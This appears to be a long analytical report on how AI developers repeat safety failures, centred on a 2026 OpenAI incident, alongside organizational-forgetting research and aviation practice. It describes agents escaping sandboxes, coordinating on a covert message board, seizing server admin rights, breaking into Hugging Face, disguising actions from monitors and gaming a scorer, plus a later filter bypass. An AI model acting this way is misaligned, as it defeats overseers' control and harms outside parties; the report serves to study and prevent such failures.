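| Leaks in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | In kind | Yes, or the new control was inadequate | Partly, depending on when training began |
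| Grok, May 2025 | Grok, Feb. 2025 | Yes, by xAI's account | Yes | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | No | In part: no test of the full prompt | Yes |

Grok's May failure is the clearest recurrence, although that judgment relies on xAI's account of an employee it never named. OpenAI's leak is not a recurrence, because OpenAI had not diagnosed an earlier leak of its own and had probably finished training GPT-5.4 before Anthropic described its large leak in April. The contractor conversations in The Next Web's headline also do not count as a recurrence on the public evidence. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges without its biological safeguards over eleven months, which is serious, but nothing suggests that it had diagnosed the same gap before.

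Whether two incidents count as the same error depends on how broadly their causes are described. Any two can look like a repeat if the description is vague enough ("insufficient testing"), and a company can always find some technical detail that differs. A useful test is whether a reasonable remedy for the first incident would have prevented the second. Checking what every reward program receives is a reasonable response to a leak of any size, and doing so after the February leak would probably have exposed the April one. Anthropic's leaks from February onward therefore belong together, even though several separate errors caused them. Tighter permissions for editing Grok's prompt would have prevented the May failure but not the July one, so by this test those two are separate.

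### Only companies that disclose can be seen to repeat themselves

Anthropic has the longest record of leaks because it has reported the most. Without its system cards and risk reports, nobody outside the company would know that any reward code had read Claude's reasoning. OpenAI appeared to have no leaks until it built a tool to search its own training runs. A developer that has published nothing about leaks may have avoided them, may never have looked, or may have found them and not disclosed them. Outsiders can't tell which, so counting admissions would make the companies that disclose least look the most reliable.

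Comparing companies by their reported repeats also gives them a reason to report less. Redwood seems aware of this, since it thanked both developers while criticizing them. It is better to compare what companies do after a disclosure, in particular how long a fault lasted before staff found it and whether its share falls in later models. OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-5.5, was unaffected. Anthropic's figures fell from 5.1% to 1.4% and then to 0.27% before rising to 2.7%, so it will meet its 0.1% target only if its next models do far better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

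## The Hugging Face incident and the warnings that preceded it

Anthropic found its leaks late because its checks did not cover what the reward code could read. At OpenAI, the most serious incident of 2026 came after staff had seen the problem several times and investigated parts of it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a detailed account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and a shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They date the warnings precisely enough to show how far each one spread.

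### Six weeks of signals

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to limit what the agents can reach and, in most cases, to keep them apart. In the spring of 2026 many sandboxes fetched software from the same internal server. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26 some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

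Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not name the team, explain what it did with the observation, or describe any fix from this period.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about unusual traffic in the research environment. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, but the benchmark may have seemed to explain the alert, since a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before the alert, and they kept them for more than a week.

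The agents' activity eventually overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuilt server no longer held the message board, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

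According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The internal team had known about the board since late May, and the June responders had known for eight days. The leaders responded to a server break-in by repairing the server and restarting the tests, which was reasonable given what they knew.

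The next day, July 8, agents reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and were active there until July 13 without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to begin shutting down the evaluation. They connected it with the attack on July 20, notified Hugging Face, and told the public on July 21.

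Each group at OpenAI knew part of what had happened. The May team knew that agents were communicating and getting online, the June responders knew about the board and which evaluation was involved, and the July leaders knew that agents had taken over a server. Anyone who knew all of this would have had good reason to ask whether the same agents would try again after a rebuild.

OpenAI's two accounts describe this failure slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have". Only the second wording implies that someone ought to have acted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts' estimates that the computing power for investigating the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, whereas stopping one evaluation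 run in June would have meant some delay and a few difficult conversations.

### What the model learned in the meantime

An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. It had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of its training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

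Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

Leaving a loophole open during training may make the model better at using loopholes, whereas a known bug in ordinary software stays the same if a company leaves it for six weeks. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages but not what the model had learned. Agents running the same model had a new message board about a day after the evaluations resumed.

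The test also pushed agents toward cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist, and they rarely gave up. The longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

OpenAI counted these tasks during its investigation, but the failures were in its records before the incident, and sorting the old results by task would have revealed the problem. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. Other unsolved tasks may just be too hard for current models and are useful for measuring the next one, so deleting every unsolved task would be a mistake. A better remedy is to let an agent report that it is stuck without being worse off than one that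 cheats. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### The corrective actions

OpenAI's plan has four parts:

- **Containment.** OpenAI is closing off outside network access from its research systems except to approved destinations. Risky model-written code has to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI will also have its own models attack these defenses regularly.
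- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors read the chain of thought and the actions of the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- **Alignment training.** Besides learning to stop safely, models will practice distrusting instructions from unauthorized agents and staying within their original task. OpenAI will set thresholds for intervening while a training run is under way.
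- **Incident response.** A single protocol will specify what staff must escalate, which teams have to respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

The 30-minute rule is the best response to the events of June 27, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, and a partial explanation of an alert would no longer be enough. The rule is also specific enough that a violation could be identified, unlike most promises in AI developers' postmortems.

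The incident protocol addresses the wider problem that knowledge in one team did not reach another, but it was the least finished part of the plan. OpenAI lists it under "Changes made" but describes nearly all of it in the future tense. The company was also still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response before the attack. Like the earlier postmortems, the plan gives no deadline for the unfinished work.

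OpenAI also turned the incident into a new evaluation, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs. Even a hundredfold drop could leave too much risk in a test of this size. About 700 agents took part in the attack. A hundredth of that is seven, and any one of them could share a stolen password with the other agents.

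The improvement also came from the controls around the model, which OpenAI had left out of the July tests to measure the model's full ability. The evaluation will be most useful if OpenAI also runs it on each new model without those controls, to show whether the tendency itself is declining.

### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. At the time, OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the break-in happened. In one test of its internal monitoring, OpenAI replayed sessions in which a long-running model had misbehaved, and the monitors missed only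 actions that OpenAI judged minor.

The claim deserves less weight, however, because OpenAI tuned its monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behavior involved, so the test was partly on a case they had been built to catch. The warning might also have come late. Agents were on the internet by the first hour of July 8 and reached Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11, so an alert a little over a day before the break-in would have come about two days after they left the sandbox.

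People already had warnings in May and June, much earlier than that. On June 27 a tool alerted staff, who investigated but let the run continue. Another alert would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

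### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI had invited researchers from the same two organizations to study the attack while its own investigation was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognized that the attack was outside their task.

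The report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports differ on points that affect the remedies.

OpenAI treats the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were sure that their tasks were impossible and had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. Hiding the answers better would have removed much of the temptation if OpenAI is right, but would have done little if Wijk and colleagues are right, in which case the impossible tasks matter more. OpenAI's shorter account partly supports Wijk and colleagues, since it describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face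 days after finding the correct answer.

The two reports also disagree about falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. All the disguised actions were small tests, and the steps that set them up were still visible. The accounts may be compatible if OpenAI's monitors read different logs, but it has not explained the difference. This matters because OpenAI's plan depends on monitors that read such records. Agents didn't seem inclined to disguise their chains of thought, which is a reason to keep monitoring them.

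The outside report has serious limits. The researchers could not query the main model, and there was so much text that they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also taken part in the attack. They caught errors in the agents' work and expect they missed others. OpenAI could also have non-public information removed. The researchers believe the report notes every redaction important to their conclusions, but they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgment calls.

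OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May signals. The terms also excluded how the behavior arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The public account of who knew what, and why the on-call staff let the run continue, therefore comes only from OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of its failure to learn from the earlier warnings.

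A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, similarly blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

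One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, September 1, 2026).

### September 20

The first publicly known test of OpenAI's corrections came less than three weeks later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. In their first successful exchange, the chatbot told it that the capital of France is Paris.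 The agent then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task.

The harm was trivial compared with July's, but the incident tested every part of the plan. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the training, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but an alert did go off, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run was then supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

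In August OpenAI had given the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of an alert covered by the 30-minute rule. An agent getting online from a sealed environment seems to fit that description, although OpenAI did not say how it classified the alert. If the rule applied, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The confusion was also about who may stop a run and when, which the incident protocol was supposed to settle.

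OpenAI afterwards blocked this route at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough. In August, it had already described two separate layers of network isolation for risky workloads, but those layers either did not protect this run or did not cover this route. A company that restores its workloads one at a time, as OpenAI did after July, can check each one against the new requirements and still make the same mistaken assumption about all of them.

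The September incident repeated July's. In both cases, an agent that could not finish its task looked for a way around its limits and found a network route that nobody had closed. Blocking every outside route except approved ones, as OpenAI had promised in August, would have prevented the September incident. The reward signal in the September run already penalized the behavior, whereas training had sometimes rewarded it before July. OpenAI nevertheless decided not to resume training that model.

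OpenAI responded much faster in September than it had in the summer. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting by staff in late May and the end of the ExploitGym runs, but in September staff stopped the run within hours. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defenses further. Pausing this much work over a few questions to a chatbot suggests that OpenAI had learned something since June about when to stop.

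### After the pause

Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident, but OpenAI announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Before restarting, OpenAI moved training into environments without internet access and had teams of its own agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the agents' findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should be isolated. The problems of July had persisted after the August overhaul, but this time OpenAI found them itself and says it fixed them before training resumed.

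Removing the internet connection is a more durable remedy than filtering it. It counts as a design change in the ranking of software fixes because it does not depend on anyone anticipating the next way around a filter. But it makes some training less realistic, because agents that will later work online have to learn from a stored copy of the web.

| Corrective action | On September 20 | What is known by December 2026 |
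|---|---|---|
| Containment | An agent got online through an uncovered route | Training environments are offline; OpenAI's agents found more flaws, which it says it fixed |
| Monitoring and the 30-minute rule | The alert worked; the automatic stop did not | OpenAI reports patches to its monitoring; METR and Redwood had not verified them |
| Alignment training | The agent broke its limits despite a penalty | OpenAI abandoned that model and reports tests for similar behavior in GPT-6.2 |
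| Incident protocol | Staff were unsure whether to stop the run | Unclear whether it is finished |

One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it created a security hole, but had not released a new version, so users still had the faulty one until OpenAI reported the flaw.

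OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It has not published how many of those cases date from before the attack on Hugging Face, or how many its staff had noticed at the time.

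## Staff turnover, growth and reorganization

In the spring and summer of 2026, warnings at OpenAI failed to reach colleagues of the people who had noticed the problem. Lessons are even harder to pass on when the people who learned them leave, when a company hires so fast that few of its staff remember the incident, or when a reorganization gives the work to somebody else. Economists call the resulting loss of knowledge organizational forgetting and have mostly measured it in industries where output is easy to count.

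### How fast organizations forget

A shipyard usually needs less labor for its fiftieth ship than for its first. To find out whether it also forgets, researchers treat experience as a stock that grows with each ship and shrinks with time:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the yard's experience in month t, q(t) is the number of ships it finished that month, and δ is the share of its experience it loses each month. The researchers look for the value of δ that best explains how much the yard produced with the labor it had. If δ is zero, a yard that stops work for a year resumes with all the experience it had.

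Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American yards building Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, lost 15% to 25% of their accumulated experience each month. Even at 15%, a yard that stopped building would have about 14% of its experience left after a year (0.85¹²). Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates, which he concluded "may well be zero". In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes a summary that puts Thompson's range at 3% to 6% a month, with half of a yard's knowledge lost in about a year. That is true only at the upper end of the range, since a yard losing 3% a month would still have 69% after a year.

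The economist Lanier Benkard found stronger signs of forgetting at Lockheed, which built its L-1011 airliner at very uneven rates. When Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft, only part of its experience carried over, much as an AI developer's fixes carry over only partly to a new AI model.

Researchers disagree about how much organizational forgetting comes from people leaving. Argote and her colleagues found no significant effect of hiring and firing in the wartime shipyards. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet found that turnover at ambulance companies accounted for twice as much forgetting as skill decay among the crews who stayed. One possible reason for the difference is that the shipyards had split the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly, while ambulance crews rely more on their own judgment.

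Written procedures seem to reduce the damage from turnover. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman studied the stores of an American retail chain over four years. Turnover lowered profits and customer service on average, but had much less effect in stores that closely followed the chain's prescribed procedures. But procedures don't preserve everything. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* finds that forgetting also affected the gains from 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. These projects are the closest equivalent to corrective actions in this research.

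An AI developer may forget faster than these studies suggest, because its staff get less practice. Shipyard workers built ships all the time, but an engineer who learned in April 2025 to distrust thumbs-up ratings may not face the same decision again for a year. Some evidence also suggests that forgetting comes in bursts after abrupt departures, so closing a whole team is a bigger risk than the same number of resignations spread over several years.

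### How growth dilutes memory

A company can lose its memory of an incident even if hardly anyone leaves. Suppose a share d of the staff leaves each year, people who remember the incident leave at the same rate as everyone else, and headcount grows by a share g each year after all hiring and leaving. The share of present staff who were there at an incident t years ago is then:

((1 − d) / (1 + g))ᵗ

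The figures in this table are illustrative:

| Staff who leave each year | Headcount | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays the same | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 30% | Stays the same | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 10% | Doubles every year | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 30% | Doubles every year | 35% | 12% | 4% |

After two years, a company that loses 30% of its staff every year without growing has a larger share of employees who were there at the start than one that loses 10% and doubles in size every year. If five randomly chosen employees review a launch, the chance that at least one of them was there two years earlier is nearly 100% at a company that loses 10% a year and stays the same size, but about 68% at the one that doubles.

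OpenAI has grown even faster than this. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later, when he was among the 30% with the longest tenure. The formula gives the same share if about 10% of staff left during that year. By his account, around 70% of OpenAI's staff in the months around the GPT-4o sycophancy update had been there for less than a year.

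Growth may affect how many staff remember an incident more than retention does, though retention gets more attention. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. If both companies doubled in size every year, 20% of Anthropic's staff and 17% of OpenAI's would have been there for an incident two years earlier.

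Growth does less harm than departures in one respect, because 81% of the witnesses still work at the company that doubles, and a newcomer who knows what to ask can find one. The formula also assumes that all staff knew about the incident, which is rarely true in a large company.

### OpenAI's safety teams

A reorganization can separate a lesson from the people responsible for it even if no one leaves. It then matters whether the team's duties, tests and documents have a new owner, which has varied at OpenAI.

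According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in late 2023 OpenAI's Safety Systems team worked against misuse of its existing models, while its Superalignment team worked on safety standards for future superintelligent ones. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. John Schulman took over the research but left for Anthropic three months later. No one seems to have defended the team's main resource, computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much.

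In September 2025 OpenAI merged the Model Behavior team, whose members had found the April version of GPT-4o too eager to praise, into the larger post-training group. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, moved to a new research project at the company. Someone was clearly still responsible for the team's work, since OpenAI kept revising the Model Spec and later published a measurement of how well its models follow it. The merger may even have helped, because people who object to a reward signal now work beside those who choose it. But these critics also report to the managers whose model they would be criticizing.

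*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger change in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new job combined research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. News of the change came out on July 10, the day before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Nothing suggests that the reorganization caused the break-in, because the first warnings were from May, but anyone who wanted to raise an alarm that week had to work out a new chain of command.

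At the end of the same month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denies this, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now own the work on biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI says it also has a leader for AI self-improvement and that all of these people report to Jain.

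The team's work continued, whatever its status. About a month after the reported change, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber abilities. Someone is therefore still responsible for lessons about biological risk or cyberattacks, but there may be no one responsible for lessons that don't fit within one subject. The Hugging Face incident involved a cyber evaluation, rewards that had taught agents to get around obstacles, and a badly isolated server. The last two belong to none of the three subjects, and only Jain, or someone above her, is responsible for every part of the incident.

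The gaps left by other departures are less clear. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also left, and names no successor for either. Some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. That autumn, David Robinson left and explained in The Atlantic that he objected to OpenAI's culture and its approach to developing AI safely. Kommersant calls him the head of safety, the title OpenAI uses for Jain, so an outsider can't easily tell which duties someone else had to take over.

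### People who change employers

Departures can also spread lessons to other companies. Leike and Schulman both took up similar work at Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, joined them there in January 2026. OpenAI kept the clause on distress that it had added to its Model Spec the previous October, and Anthropic gained someone who knew why such rules are hard to get right. This may be an improvement for the industry. However, no public evidence connects any specific safeguard at Anthropic to these three people, and employees are not allowed to take confidential test results or training data to a new employer.

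Anthropic has also lost people who knew its lessons well. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and was first author of an early study of sycophancy in language models, resigned in February 2026. The company kept testing for sycophancy after he left, and its results continued to improve with Claude Sonnet 5, which is good evidence that the lesson no longer depended on him.

Much less information is available about xAI. At least three of its twelve founders had left by August 2025, a month after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. Business Insider reported that in September the company laid off about 500 annotators, who label and grade training examples. Annotators learn from experience which kinds of bad answers recur, but xAI has published too little about who checks Grok for outsiders to know whether anyone recorded what these workers had learned.

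### Repeated warnings about security

Staff warned about security problems at OpenAI for at least four years, while the people in charge changed. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* carries a Reuters report from November 2026, in which five people describe warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board that began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which it tested new models, although employees often modified these tools.

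In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments out. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and says the firing had nothing to do with the memo. A spokesperson told Jackson that the company had found and fixed the underlying issue (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

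The fix may well have closed the hacker's way in, but the warnings were also about how much an intruder could see once inside. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Limiting what each account could open would have reduced the damage in both breaches, so the 2026 breach is at least a partial recurrence. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted, but the allegation again concerns how much one employee could find.

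DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees also warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the newest models were not being adequately monitored during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could launch on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but The Times saw the messages.

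OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations, invests heavily in security, and has recently shown its security program "doing its job". It says that the shared repository contains only part of its code and none of its model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The last point is partly a concession, because the three people had said regular reviews were missing. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, joined in October 2024, after the forum breach and Aschenbrenner's departure. Reuters does not report what he learned about the earlier warnings when he took over.

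A company can make such a handover easier by keeping a list of warnings. Under OpenAI's (2026) *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, the Compliance team tracks every safety concern that staff escalate to it. That record remains after the people who raised and received the concern leave. But the policy asks employees to try normal discussion first, and it does not require anyone to record a concern at that stage. The two employees who emailed executives may have left no record outside their inboxes.

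Even an escalated concern can end without a remedy. The policy aims to establish whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information, not whether they decide correctly. Compliance may close a concern after concluding that a decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement". Reports of misconduct normally get an update within 30 days, but the policy sets no deadline for safety concerns and requires no later check on whether the risk has gone away. Five people could raise the same concern in five successive years and each be correctly told who had decided. A yearly count of how often staff had raised each risk would reveal this pattern with little effort.

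Retaining lessons also depends on staff being willing to speak up. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a company note of October 9, 2026, about Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In an open letter, the three urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI agreed with them about monitoring and replied that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot check its account of the dismissals. Much of what the researchers knew about monitoring survives in OpenAI's published tests, but colleagues who are unsure why the three were dismissed may keep their own concerns to themselves.

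### Moving engineers to security

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganized in response to a lesson. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems and, according to one of Reuters' sources, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the work. This left fewer people to keep products running, which makes it stronger evidence of learning than a paragraph in a postmortem. The change did not prevent the escape of September 20, but the company had had only a few weeks to repair years of neglect.

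Reassigning engineers does not make the lesson permanent. Some of them will eventually return to product work, and the reviews and access controls they set up will decay unless a standing team takes them over. The services they left also need new owners, or OpenAI may have fewer security incidents but more outages.

In early November, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint", in a statement reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The word "sprint" suggests that the work comes in bursts. OpenAI hired Cathedral Systems for it, a startup that had just claimed to have hacked into Anthropic. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, and exceptional findings can earn up to $172,000. The rewards may last longer than the sprint, because they attract people who can look for flaws without knowing what OpenAI's staff remember.

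Better security can make a company more likely to lose the lessons of past incidents. Fixing the security weaknesses that employees described means letting fewer people read each document, yet the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests in July 2026 lacked information that colleagues already had. A company can restrict the details of its research and still send everyone who runs tests a short account of every incident, including who to ask about it.

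### When models write the code

Coding agents are an extreme case of turnover. An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, which in the dilution formula amounts to replacing the whole workforce every session. To compensate, developers keep instruction files with their code, which the agent reads before it starts work. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, and several other tools use AGENTS.md. After a failure, a team can add the lesson to the file so that every later session begins with it.

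A new engineer may skim the operating manual once, in her first week, while an agent reads its instructions every time. Suppose Larkfield, the company that refunded customers twice, has an agent rewrite its payment code. The check that rejects a second refund may look redundant, because the payment provider currently rejects duplicates too. If Larkfield has written in those instructions that the check should stay, and why, the agent has a reason to keep it.

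But an agent may read an instruction and still not follow it. An agent that follows an instruction in 99.5% of the 2,000 sessions a month where it matters will break it ten times a month. Instruction files also tend to grow after each failure until they contain hundreds of instructions, some contradictory, and a new model may weigh them differently from the one they were written for. For Larkfield, a regression test that fails when the refund check is missing is safer than an instruction not to delete the check.

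Someone also has to decide which instructions to remove. A team can run the same tasks with and without an instruction and see whether the agent's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the current model may not need the instruction, but the next one might, so it is better to keep the test after deleting the instruction and rerun it whenever the model changes.

Agents may weaken human memory too. An engineer who approves an agent's repair in ten minutes may not remember the fault at all, while one who spends a night tracing it remembers it for years. If agents both diagnose and repair faults, the written record may be the company's only memory of them, and an agent can write a plausible explanation that is wrong. On the other hand, agents can read every old postmortem before each change, which no employee would do. Reuters' sources said this ability is also a danger, because the size of OpenAI's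 shared repository may once have deterred intruders, but an agent can now search it for them.

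## How aviation keeps the lessons of accidents

Airlines lose staff too, and they replace their aircraft every few decades. Yet new pilots follow procedures that go back to crashes they may never have heard of. Aviation keeps its lessons in numbered recommendations, legal orders, manuals and simulator exercises, so they remain after the people who learned them leave, and it often gives someone a duty to act on them.

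Airline accident rates have fallen over the long run. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures showing that American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures between 1957 and 1960 and 3.8 between 1981 and 1986. Worldwide, the airlines' trade association, IATA, counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, 2026). Better engines, radar and weather forecasts account for part of the improvement, so these rates alone can't show how much airlines learned from accidents.

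### From a crash to a binding rule

After a crash, a government body investigates. Annex 13 to the treaty that governs international civil aviation gives this duty to the country where the accident happened. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from the UN's aviation agency, explains that the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may also take part. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days, which they may keep confidential, and ICAO encourages them to publish a final report within 12 months. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, and the current edition of the annex, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), excludes blame and liability from their task.

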